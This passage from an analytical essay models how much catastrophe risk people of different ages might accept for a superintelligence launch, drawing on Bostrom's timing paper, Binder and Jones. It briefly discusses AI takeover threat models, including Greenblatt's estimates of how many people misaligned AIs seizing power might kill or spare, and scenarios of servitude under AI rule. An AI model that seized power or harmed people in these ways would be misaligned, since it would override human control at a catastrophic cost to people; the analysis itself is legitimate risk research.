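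Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told the Wall Street Journal that proving an anti-ageing effect would take a decade, and he dismissed talk of soon doubling lifespans as "absolute nonsense" (Negrin Ochoa, 2026, *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*). Other approaches are at an earlier stage. In April 2026, a doctor in California injected ER-100, a treatment meant to return old cells to a younger state, into the eye of a man with glaucoma (National Geographic, 2026, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*).

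The gain may also have a ceiling. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, is hopeful about new treatments but notes that biologists still disagree about whether human lifespan has a fundamental limit. If it does, and medicine can't lift it, the 20-year gain may be closer to the truth than the 1,400-year one.

Bostrom accepts part of the argument about delay. He expects AI systems just short of AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach people around the world. Yet his models include no such delay for superintelligence, which might get around some of these obstacles, for example by finding early signs in the blood that predict later health. Researchers would still need human data to check that the signs were reliable, and Teslo reports that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted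 as a predictive measure for osteoporosis trials. Whether there is a delay hardly changes the risk the 20-year-old could accept, but for the patient it matters more than whether AI adds 20 years of life or 1,400.

### When the bad outcome is not death

So far, a failed launch has killed everyone. It could also leave some people alive, perhaps under the rule of an AI, or leave them in conditions worse than death. Write B for the average value of a failed launch to the person, measured in years of ordinary life. If everyone dies, B is zero. If some people survive and have lives worth living, B is positive, and if enough of them suffer badly, it is negative. The breakeven risk of a failed launch is

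p = (L₁ − L₀)/(L₁ − B).

Here p is the probability of losing control of the AI or of some other disaster, no longer the probability that everyone dies. If B is at least as large as L₀, a failed launch is no worse for the person than refusing, so they would accept launch at any value of p.

This is how Bostrom arrives at 97 percent, which refers to the probability of human extinction. He adds that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence, one that doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended, could plausibly be as high as 100 percent, because such a system might not kill everyone.

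In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of complete extinction would be about 25 percent. A purely self-interested person should use the first number, since it is their own chance of dying in a takeover.

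Greenblatt considers the possibilities that AIs might kill people to win or keep power, might want them dead for its own sake, or might destroy their environment while building industry on a vast scale. He thinks the last danger is smaller than it looks, because sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use a tiny fraction of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough to make AIs spare them. A commenter who followed the same reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even that much at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, held a view closer to Greenblatt's. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

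If Greenblatt is right that half would die, and if the survivors would live as long as they would have without AI, B is half of L₀. With 20 years to gain and no treatment lag, the 20-year-old's breakeven rises from 25 to 40 percent, the 85-year-old's from 77 to 87 percent, and the patient's from 98 to 99 percent. For any of them to reach 100 percent, survivors would have to live at least twice as long as they would have without AI, which means another 120 years for the 20-year-old but only one more year for the patient. Bostrom's 100 percent therefore requires misaligned AIs to spare many people and let them have much of the new medicine.

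Outcomes worse than death have the opposite effect, and they affect even a person with almost nothing to lose. Take the patient with six months left, and let a successful launch give them 1,400 good years straight away. If failure always meant death, their breakeven would be 99.96 percent. Now suppose that one failure in four leaves them in servitude for 1,400 years, and that they rate each of those years as bad as a good year is good. B is −0.25 × 1,400, or −350, and the breakeven is

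(1,400 − 0.5)/(1,400 + 350) = 80%.

If they thought each year of servitude three times as bad, the breakeven would fall to 57 percent. A shorter prognosis would not raise either number, because a patient close to death loses little by dying but is not protected from something worse.

The medicine that makes the gain so large could also make these outcomes last longer. One reader of Bostrom's forum post pointed out that the power to cure all disease and ageing implies the power to inflict fates far worse than any possible today. The danger remains even if AI is aligned, since powerful people could use an obedient one to dominate everyone else. One commenter noted that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than humans. Another replied that rulers also enjoy dominating other people, and machines can't replace people for that purpose.

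There is no conclusive evidence on how often failure would take this form. Greenblatt says outcomes as bad as death or worse are possible, but gives no probability for them. The patient's breakeven depends heavily on that probability. It would be 99 percent if one failure in a hundred led to the 1,400 years of servitude in the example, and 67 percent if half of them did.

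## Calculate the breakeven for AI sooner or later

If AI offers a very large gain, the three people have nearly the same now-or-never breakeven. They can still want very different launch dates, because their chances of surviving a wait differ so much.

### Launching today or in ten years

Suppose developers could launch AI today at a catastrophe risk of p, or D years from now at a lower risk of q. Write V for the person's life expectancy after a successful launch, whenever it happens. Launching today gives them (1 − p) × V years on average. If they wait, they live through some or all of the delay, which gives them A years on average. They then benefit if they are still alive and the later launch succeeds. The two options are equal when

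p = 1 − S(D) × (1 − q) − A/V.

If V is very large, A/V is close to zero, and the breakeven for launching today is about

p ≈ 1 − S(D) × (1 − q).

Suppose waiting ten years would lower the risk to 5 percent. The 20-year-old has a 99.1 percent chance of surviving the wait, so their breakeven is 1 − 0.991 × 0.95, or about 6 percent. The 85-year-old has a 23.1 percent chance, so their breakeven is 78 percent. The patient will almost certainly be dead by then, so their breakeven is nearly 100 percent.

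The extra risk worth taking today is p − q, which equals (1 − S(D)) × (1 − q). When the later risk is small, this is roughly the chance of dying during the wait. The 85-year-old has a 77 percent chance of dying within ten years and would accept 73 extra percentage points of risk to avoid the delay.

| Length of wait | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient, steady hazard | Patient, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
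| 1 year | 5.1% | 12% | 87% | 75% |
| 2 years | 5.1% | 20% | 98% | 91% |
| 5 years | 5.4% | 44% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 years | 5.9% | 78% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 20 years | 7.4% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 99% |

*Own calculations of the highest risk worth accepting today if waiting would reduce it to 5 percent. They use the approximate formula and the survival probabilities given earlier, and assume no treatment lag.*

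The approximation overstates the case for haste at age 20. With a V of 1,400 years, A/V is about 10/1,400, or 0.7 percentage points, which lowers the 20-year-old's ten-year breakeven from 5.9 to 5.1 percent. This removes most of the extra risk the 20-year-old seemed willing to take, because their next ten years are almost as safe as life after AI would be. For the other two people, the correction is no more than half a percentage point.

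The size of the gain matters much less here than it did for now or never. If AI added only 20 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive at the launch, the breakevens for the same ten-year wait would be slightly below 5 percent for the 20-year-old and about 59 and 98 percent for the other two. By 30, the 20-year-old would have fewer years to lose in a catastrophe, so they would rather face the same risk later.

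The formula also shows how long a given improvement in safety is worth waiting for. If waiting would cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, it is worthwhile when the person's chance of surviving the wait is above 84 percent (0.80/0.95). The 20-year-old would wait more than 45 years for this improvement, the 85-year-old about two years, and the patient 31 days.

### When the risk falls a little every year

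Safety research is more likely to reduce the risk gradually than all at once, so there are many possible launch dates to compare. Binder's 2021 model is the simplest way to find the best one. In it, humanity faces a steady background risk of extinction from threats such as nuclear war and bioweapons. An aligned superintelligence would end that risk permanently, and a misaligned one would kill everyone. The only goal is to reach an aligned superintelligence, and the probability of doing so is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds.

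Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch and raises the chance that the launch succeeds. It is better to wait as long as the chance of success is growing proportionally faster than the background danger is reducing the chance of survival. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

Write h for the hazard of dying while waiting and r for the continuous rate of safety progress. For a risk that falls 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe at a rate of r × p per year. It also costs h × (1 − p) per year, the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Setting the two equal gives

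p = h/(h + r).

With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and 10 percent annual safety progress, humanity should launch AI once the risk from it falls to about 1 percent. Selfish actors accept more risk because they use a larger hazard in the formula. In Binder's example, a government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at a risk of about 9 percent.

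This leads to what Binder called a risk compensation effect. Suppose researchers publish a safety technique that cuts the risk from 12 to 6 percent. The risk is still far too high for humanity as a whole, but it is now low enough for the frightened government to launch. Because the government would not have launched at 12 percent, publishing the technique has raised the immediate risk of extinction from zero to 6 percent.

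Binder's model gives no value to life before the launch. Bostrom adds it in his first appendix. A year of waiting is also a year of life, worth 1/V when measured as a fraction of the life expectancy after success. The benefits and costs of waiting are then equal when r × p + 1/V = h × (1 − p), and solving for p gives the launch-now threshold:

p = (h − 1/V)/(h + r).

With Bostrom's 40 years before AI and 1,400 after it, h is 1/40 and the threshold is 19 percent if risk falls 10 percent a year. From a higher starting risk p₀, the best wait is

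D = (1/r) × ln(p₀/threshold),

which is simply the time the risk takes to fall to the threshold. Starting from 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years.

The same method applies to the three people, who have 60, 6 and 0.5 years left, if each person's hazard is set to one divided by their life expectancy. Their thresholds are then about 13, 61 and 95 percent.

Under a constant hazard, the threshold equals the now-or-never breakeven multiplied by h/(h + r). The breakeven depends on the size of the gain from AI, and h/(h + r) depends on how dangerous it is to wait. When the gain is huge, the breakeven is close to 100 percent for everybody, so nearly all the difference between people's thresholds comes from the danger of waiting.

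Bostrom shows that h/(h + r) is also a ceiling on the launch-now threshold, however long or good life after AI might be, because a person facing a higher risk does better by waiting for the odds to improve. Discounting changes the ceiling but doesn't remove it. With the constant hazards above, an endless life after AI would raise the 20-year-old's now-or-never breakeven to 100 percent, but would raise their launch-now threshold only from 13 to 14 percent.

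### How long Bostrom's average person would wait

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The following are some of his results.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
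| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Best delay before launch, from the forum version of Bostrom's paper, with one entry corrected.*

The corrected entry is the 31.4 years for a 95 percent risk that falls 1 percent a year. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, the same as the cell to its left. A commenter who programmed the model found the mistake, and Bostrom's formula also gives 31.4. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusions.

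Launching early is best when safety improves either very slowly, because waiting gains little, or very quickly, because a short wait is enough. Long delays are best only when the rate of progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. The longest delay in Bostrom's full table is 58 years, for a risk of 99 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year.

Häggström was alarmed that the best choice in some cases is to launch immediately at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. In this table, that is the best choice only when safety never improves. Waiting then achieves nothing, so the choice is effectively between launching now and never launching, and 95 percent is just under the 97 percent breakeven. If the risk falls even 1 percent a year, Bostrom's average person should wait three decades.

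The exact length of the delay matters little, because quite different delays give almost the same life expectancy. With a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, the best delay is 8.1 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120.8 years. Launching immediately gives 1,120.0 years, and waiting five years gives 1,094, about 2 percent below the maximum. Even a slight preference for caution could therefore justify waiting several more years.

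The same commenter was troubled by another case, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 5 percent a year. In the model, the best choice is to wait 8.8 years and launch at a risk of 32 percent, which gives people an average of 774 years to live. The commenter thought it would be better to wait a few decades until the risk was close to zero. Waiting 40 years would reduce the risk to 6 percent, but it would also cut the average to about 507 years because 63 percent of people would die during the wait. The argument for launching at 32 percent therefore depends on the assumed death rate.

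### What a constant hazard hides

That death rate is too high for the early years. A hazard of 1/40 means about 2.5 percent of the population die each year. Bostrom himself says that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive, which is less than a third of the rate in the model.

If risk falls 10 percent a year, using the true rate lowers the population's threshold for launching now from 19 to 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay would be around ten years instead of eight months, with a rough allowance for death rates rising as today's population ages. This greatly changes one of Bostrom's main results without changing his values or his hopes for AI.

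The error is worst for the young. A 20-year-old's current hazard is about 0.0007, not 1/60. Bostrom assumes the same hazard after a successful launch, so h equals 1/V and the threshold is zero.

| | One divided by life expectancy | Threshold | Actual current hazard | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 0.017 | 13% | 0.0007 | about 0 |
| 50-year-old | 0.031 | 22% | 0.004 | 3% |
| 70-year-old | 0.063 | 37% | 0.018 | 14% |
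| 85-year-old | 0.167 | 61% | 0.08 | 43% |
| Patient, steady hazard | 2 | 95% | 2 | 95% |

*Own calculations, with risk falling 10 percent a year and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success. The actual hazards for the first four rows come from the 2024 US life table and combine both sexes.*

An 85-year-old with a hazard of 0.1 per year, slightly above the rate for an American man of that age, would have a threshold of 48 percent. The patient example assumes a constant hazard, so the two methods give the same result. If AI could make life much safer than it is for a 20-year-old today, the 20-year-old's threshold would rise, but never above 0.7 percent.

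A threshold of zero means that the 20-year-old loses nothing today by waiting a little longer for AI. As they age, their mortality hazard rises while the risk of catastrophe falls, and a launch eventually becomes worthwhile.

| Risk today, falling 10% a year | Bostrom's average person | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 23 years | launch now | launch now |
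| 50% | 9 years | 28 years | 1 year | launch now |
| 80% | 14 years | 31 years | 4 years | launch now |

*Best delay. The first column of results is Bostrom's. The others are own calculations, with hazards that rise with age as in the 2024 US life table, a steady hazard of 2 for the patient, and no treatment lag.*

By the time the 20-year-old wants to launch, the risk has fallen to 2 or 3 percent. With a constant hazard of 1/60 and a starting risk of 20 percent, they would have waited only four years and launched at a risk of 13 percent.

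Even if safety never improves and the risk stays at 50 percent, the 20-year-old should put off the launch until their early thirties, when their yearly chance of dying reaches about 0.14 percent. Until then, life is nearly as safe as AI could make it, so a launch would only make them face the 50 percent risk sooner.

In the case that troubled the commenter, where a 50 percent risk falls 5 percent a year, the 20-year-old would wait about 34 years and launch when the risk is around 9 percent. The 85-year-old and the patient would launch immediately, at 50 percent. None of the three would choose the 32 percent that is best for Bostrom's average person.

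Life tables reflect deaths in ordinary years, so they leave out almost all the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which is a reason for the young to hurry. Replying to a comment on the forum version, Bostrom stressed that such disasters could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. Another commenter put the risk of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1 percent a year. If that is right, and if such a disaster would kill the 20-year-old but successful AI would prevent it, the 20-year-old's threshold rises from zero to about 9 percent, while the patient's barely changes. A young person's view of the best launch date may therefore depend less on their health than on how dangerous they think the world is without advanced AI.

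### Pausing once AI is available

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate and developers could launch at any time. In Bostrom's more realistic model, they must first learn to build AGI and can then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve faster during the pause than before it, because researchers would have the actual system to study, could test it under controlled conditions, and could use its abilities to help with safety work. Progress would later slow as they solved the easier problems.

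He divides the pause into four stages. Risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A risk of 50 percent would fall to about 35 percent by the end of the first stage and 26 percent by the end of the second. After five more years at the 5 percent rate, it would still be about 20 percent.

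If AGI were available today and the third stage brought 5 percent progress a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These results also assume some discounting, risk aversion and improvement in the quality of life. Each pause ends exactly when one of the stages does, so the recommended lengths depend largely on Bostrom's guesses about how long each stage would last, and there is no experience with AGI to check them against. His more general point, that a month of delay is most valuable when researchers are learning fastest, is more robust.

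Even so, a short pause is long for someone with months to live. During the first 3.6 months, the patient has a 45 percent chance of dying, the 85-year-old about 2 percent, and the 20-year-old about 0.02 percent. Over the same period, the catastrophe risk falls by about 30 percent of its starting value. Waiting those 3.6 months is worthwhile for the patient only if the risk starts above 73 percent, for the 85-year-old if it starts above about 7 percent, and for the 20-year-old at practically any starting risk.

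With a starting risk of 50 percent, and leaving out discounting and risk aversion, the patient would skip the pause. The 85-year-old would wait 1.3 years, through the two fastest stages, and the 20-year-old would wait about 29 years. Bostrom's "brief pause" is a compromise that is too long for the patient and far too short for the 20-year-old.

The patient would have more to gain from reaching AGI sooner. Bostrom considers a case in which AGI is five years away, today's risk is 20 percent, and safety improves 10 percent a year until AGI arrives. If developers could choose their speed freely, the best plan would be to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan would raise the patient's chance of living until the launch from 1 in 22,000 to about 7 percent. Developers can't simply choose to build AGI at once, though, and Bostrom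 accepts that its arrival depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition.

A lag between launch and treatment gives the patient less reason to launch soon, and also lowers their now-or-never breakeven. If a cure always came five years after launch, their launch-now threshold would drop from 95 to about 11 percent, even with 1,400 years to gain and risk falling 10 percent a year.

In Bostrom's model, developers can also test the system during the pause. At the start, they don't know whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. But developers can use them to launch early after a run of passes or wait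 longer after failures.

Testing can lower or raise the risk at launch. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both are improvements by Bostrom's measure, which combines risk with the cost of delay, but the 20-year-old would prefer the first and the patient would prefer the second.

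The world might also grow more dangerous once systems close to AGI exist, for example if they help people make bioweapons. If death rates doubled at that point, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months. Falling death rates would lengthen the best pause.

A developer ahead of its rivals could pause alone until they caught up. Bostrom thinks this would avoid many of the problems of a government ban, but he estimates that no developer is currently more than a few months ahead. That might be enough for the first stage of his pause, but not for the second.

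### Would the launch ever come?

A commenter on the forum version argued that Bostrom's reasoning could postpone AI forever. Suppose the best delay is three years. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, so the average remaining life expectancy is still 40 years. Anyone who ran the model again would get another three-year delay, and the same would happen every year.

This overlooks the safety progress made during the year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is 8.4 years, so the launch date is the same. The threshold stays at 19 percent while the risk falls towards it. New births don't change this as long as the population's death rate stays the same.

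The commenter would be right if the promised progress never came. Researchers might keep forecasting that the risk will fall 10 percent a year and keep finding it at 50 percent, and each new calculation would then give another 9.4-year wait. But the error would be in the forecast, and once people accept that safety isn't improving, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once.

Bostrom describes two other ways the delay could become endless. First, people give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to distant ones, so they might postpone the launch each time its date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off entering the cold water. Second, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always prefer to wait, and by the time their preferred date arrives, a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

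The 20-year-old in this example faces the second danger. With a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, they would choose to launch in 23 years. By then the risk would be about 1.8 percent, but a new 20-year-old in charge would want to wait another 11 years, until it was about 0.6 percent. The waits would get shorter but never end, because each new 20-year-old starts with a threshold of about zero. Nobody who was 85 at the beginning would live to see a launch.

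Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in practice. He is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide control over timing. But the leaders of such organisations are usually much older than 20. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from February 2026 about the paper, describes Western politics as something of a gerontocracy and says its ageing leaders have an extra incentive to rush. If risk falls 10 percent a year, an American man of 70 has a launch-now threshold of about 17 percent. If the risk started at 20 percent, a purely selfish leader of that age would want to launch after about one year.

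## Adjust for discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The breakevens so far give every year of life equal value, however far off it is and whether the person spends it in pain or in perfect health. Few people value their lives that way. Changing these assumptions makes little difference to the breakeven for the patient with six months left, but it can cut the 20-year-old's now-or-never breakeven from 96% to 15%.

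### Discounting

At a discount rate of 3 percent, even an endless life is worth only 1/0.03, or about 33 years. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth almost the same. With a constant hazard m and a discount rate ρ, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. The now-or-never breakeven becomes

p = 1 − A/C,

where A is the discounted value of life without AI and C is its value after a successful launch.

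C is now about 33 for everyone. If each person's hazard is one divided by their life expectancy, A is 21 years for the 20-year-old, 5.1 for the 85-year-old and 0.49 for the patient, which gives breakevens of 34, 84 and 98 percent respectively.

The 34 percent is too high because a constant hazard of 1/60 implies that many 20-year-olds die in their twenties and thirties, which makes A too small. A 20-year-old who was sure to live exactly 60 more years would have an A of 27.8 and a breakeven of about 15 percent. With ages at death spread out as in the US life table, the breakeven is about 17 percent.

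| Discount rate | 20-year-old, constant hazard | 20-year-old, sure of 60 more years | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 38% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 3% | 34% | 15% | 84% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 24% | 4% | 77% | 97.5% |

*Own calculations of the now-or-never breakeven, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success and no treatment lag. The discount rates are the low, medium and high values in Bostrom's paper.*

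Discounting lowers the breakeven risk most for the young, because the extra years begin only when the person would otherwise have died. For the 20-year-old, that is about 60 years away, and at a 3 percent discount rate, a year of life then counts for about a sixth of a year now. The patient's extra years begin in six months and keep nearly all their value. The pattern also holds for a modest gain. If AI added only 20 years, a 3 percent rate would lower the 20-year-old's breakeven from 25 to 8 percent, the 85-year-old's from 77 to 70 percent, and the patient's from 98 to 97 percent.

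The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether a self-interested person should discount at all. Some people care as much about their later years as about their next ones, and others think it irrational not to. There is also some evidence against discounting. *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models* describes an earlier study that compared several ways of predicting how people rank different courses of health. The combination that predicted best used a discount rate of zero. The study did not cover lives lasting centuries, though, and someone who doesn't discount the next decade could still care little about the year 3000.

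Discounting also changes the launch-now threshold. Each year of waiting now costs a person that year's chance of dying plus a 3 percent fall in the value of whatever comes afterwards. The threshold is

p = (h + ρ − 1/V)/(h + ρ + r),

where h is the current hazard, r is the rate of safety progress, and V is the discounted value of life after a successful launch. Discounting makes V much smaller, so the years before the launch count for more. With risk falling 10 percent a year, the 85-year-old's threshold drops from 43 to 37 percent and the patient's from 95 to 94. Starting from a 20 percent risk, Bostrom's average person would wait 2.6 years instead of eight months.

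The 20-year-old's threshold stays at zero. Their life is already as safe as it would be just after a successful launch, so if it is also just as good, they would gain nothing from an earlier launch.

### Quality of life before and after AI

Write q₀ for the quality of a person's life now and q₁ for its quality after a successful launch. The now-or-never breakeven is then

p = 1 − (q₀ × A)/(q₁ × C).

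Suppose someone has a painful, disabling illness and rates their health at 0.5. If AI cured the illness without adding any years, their breakeven risk would be 50 percent, whether they were 20, were 85 or had six months to live, because the cure would double the value of their remaining time.

If AI also gave them a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the illness would raise the breakeven risk most for the young. At a 3 percent discount rate, rating their present health at 0.5 instead of 1 raises the breakeven from 15 to 57 percent for the 20-year-old, from 84 to 92 percent for the 85-year-old, and from 98.5 to 99.2 percent for the dying patient. The patient's breakeven changes little because they have so little time left to spend in pain.

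Medicine has a similar calculation for drugs that improve health but carry a continuing risk of death. ISPOR's *The QALY Model Upside-Down* (2014) describes a proof that, if every healthy year counts equally, the extra death rate a person would tolerate is inversely proportional to their remaining life expectancy. For a drug that doubled quality of life, the 20-year-old would accept an extra death rate of about 1.7 percent a year, the 85-year-old about 17 percent a year, and the patient about 2 per year, which would double their current death rate. All three would accept the same 50 percent risk of death if they faced it only once. If an AI stayed dangerous for decades, older people could therefore accept a higher annual risk from it than younger people, even if it offered only better health.

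The formula fails for someone whose present life is worse than death. Their q₀ is negative, so the breakeven risk exceeds 100 percent. They would accept any risk, but only because they would prefer death to life without AI. Health economists disagree about how far below zero such ratings should go. *Drop Dead* (2020) questions whether scales for measuring health need to place death at zero. That anchor might be unnecessary for comparing two arthritis treatments, but it is needed for the AI gamble because death is one of the possible outcomes.

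AI might also make life better than full health is today, for instance through greater wealth, sharper minds or more free time. If life after AI were twice as good, the 20-year-old's now-or-never breakeven at a 3 percent discount rate would rise from 15 to 57 percent. If it were ten times as good, the breakeven would be 91 percent. The breakeven approaches 100 percent as life after AI improves, because the only alternative in this case is never having that life.

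By contrast, the launch-now threshold still has an upper limit, however good life after AI might be. Discounting raises that limit from h/(h + r) to (h + ρ)/(h + ρ + r).

| Discount rate and quality of life after AI | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same as now | 0 | 43% | 95% |
| None, twice as good | 0.3% | 43% | 95% |
| 3%, same as now | 0 | 37% | 94% |
| 3%, twice as good | 11% | 44% | 94% |
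| 3%, ten times as good | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| 3%, infinitely good | 23% | 51% | 95% |

*Own calculations of the launch-now threshold, using actual current hazards, risk falling 10 percent a year and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success.*

The 20-year-old's threshold reaches 11 percent only when a discount rate is combined with a better future. They want the better life soon almost entirely because they are impatient, since their discount rate is 3 percent and their chance of dying is 0.07 percent a year. If the catastrophe risk started at 20 percent, they would wait about five years instead of 23, and if it started at 50 percent, about 14 years instead of 28.

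Bostrom points out that discounting can therefore work in either direction. If AI only lengthens life, a higher discount rate always favours a later launch, because the extra years are far away. If AI also makes life much better, the improvement starts on launch day, and an impatient person wants it sooner. The formula for the threshold gives the point where the effect reverses. Discounting favours speed when

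q₁/q₀ > 1 + (h − m₁)/r,

where m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch. With risk falling 10 percent a year, any improvement in quality is enough for the 20-year-old. For the 85-year-old, life after AI would have to be at least 1.75 times as good as now. For the patient, it would have to be about 20 times as good, because with a hazard of 2 a year they already have all the reason to hurry that they could need.

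### Risk aversion over lifespan

One way to describe risk aversion over lifespan is with a power utility function, which economists also call constant relative risk aversion. A remaining life of x years has the value

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures how quickly additional years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. Bostrom's main value is 0.26, which makes the value of a life proportional to x^0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would accept a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying at once only if the chance of dying were below 40 percent.

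For the now-or-never choice, the breakeven is

p = 1 − (L₀/L₁)^(1 − γ),

where L₀ and L₁ are life expectancy without AI and after a successful launch. With 1,400 years after success and no discounting, a γ of 0.26 gives breakevens of 90 percent for the 20-year-old, 98 percent for the 85-year-old and 99.7 percent for the patient. These are slightly lower than before, but all three people would still accept enormous risks.

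The 0.26 comes from surveys in health economics, where Bostrom finds typical estimates of the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85. For one of his sources, *Towards a better QALY model* (2006), Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues interviewed two random samples of the Spanish public. They asked 977 people how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years in various states of health. They asked another 300 about lives in which health changed partway through, and used the first group's answers to predict the second's. A power function with an exponent of 0.65 predicted the second group's answers best. It did clearly better than counting every year equally, and better than an exponential function, the main alternative.

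These interviews are a weak basis for valuing 1,400 years. Respondents imagined lives of about ten years, and the researchers replaced anyone with a severe illness, so the sample contained nobody like the dying patient. The researchers also asked people to trade a longer life for a healthier one, with no gamble involved, and according to the working paper behind the article, the exponent may reflect impatience as well as attitudes to risk. Applying both this exponent and a 3 percent discount rate may therefore count the same impatience twice. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* raises a similar problem with quality weights, because people who care less about distant years give them up more easily and so seem to value good health more.

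The curvature could also be much stronger. In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people each made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter life without them. The exponent that fitted their choices was 0.415.

| Exponent (1 − γ) | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every year counts equally) | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
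| 0.74 (Bostrom's main value) | 90% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.65 (Spanish surveys) | 87% | 97% | 99.4% |
| 0.415 (online survey) | 73% | 90% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 42% | 55% |

*Own calculations of the now-or-never breakeven, without discounting and with a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success.*

As the exponent approaches zero, everybody's breakeven also approaches zero. At a γ of 1, the function becomes a logarithm, which assigns minus infinity to the zero years left after immediate death. Even the smallest chance of immediate death then outweighs any possible benefit, and the same is true for every γ above 1. Under this formula, a patient with one hour to live would refuse a treatment that offered 1,400 healthy years if it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of killing them at once. Nobody behaves like this, so the formula is flawed.

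One fix is to include the years a person has already lived, so that death at 20 counts as a life of 20 years instead of zero. With logarithmic utility over the whole lifespan, the breakeven is 67 percent for the 20-year-old, 98 percent for the 85-year-old and 99.7 percent for a 50-year-old patient with six months left. Bostrom avoids the problem by keeping γ well below 1. As a check, he tries an exponential function, in which additional years lose value faster as life gets longer. With his parameter setting and no discounting, the 20-year-old's breakeven is about 79 percent.

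Discounting is therefore a much stronger reason for caution than the risk aversion in Bostrom's main model. With a γ of 0.26 and a 3 percent discount rate, the breakeven risks are about 11 percent for the 20-year-old, 75 percent for the 85-year-old and 96 percent for the patient. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, they rise to 47, 85 and 97 percent.

Risk aversion also delays the best launch date. Someone who dies in a failed launch ten years from now gets ten more years than if the launch failed today, and a risk-averse person gives those first years extra weight. With a 3 percent discount rate, a future twice as good and a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, the 20-year-old would wait about seven years instead of five. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change his results. That is true for the values he tries, but they only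 go up to a γ of 0.35, and the online survey implies 0.585.

### How much risk is extra income worth?

AI might make people much richer without making them live longer. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept for each kind of benefit. In his model, the value of a year with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

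This γ measures how quickly extra income loses value, so it can't be compared with Bostrom's 0.26, which applies to extra years. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without the constant ū, being alive would be worse than being dead. The value of a year also can never exceed ū, however rich a person becomes. Jones sets ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000.

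Jones assumes that without AI, incomes grow 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. In the scenarios with AI, growth rises to 10 percent or everyone becomes infinitely rich at once, and the death rate may also halve. The following are the highest one-off extinction risks worth accepting.

| γ (over income) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the deaths |
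|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
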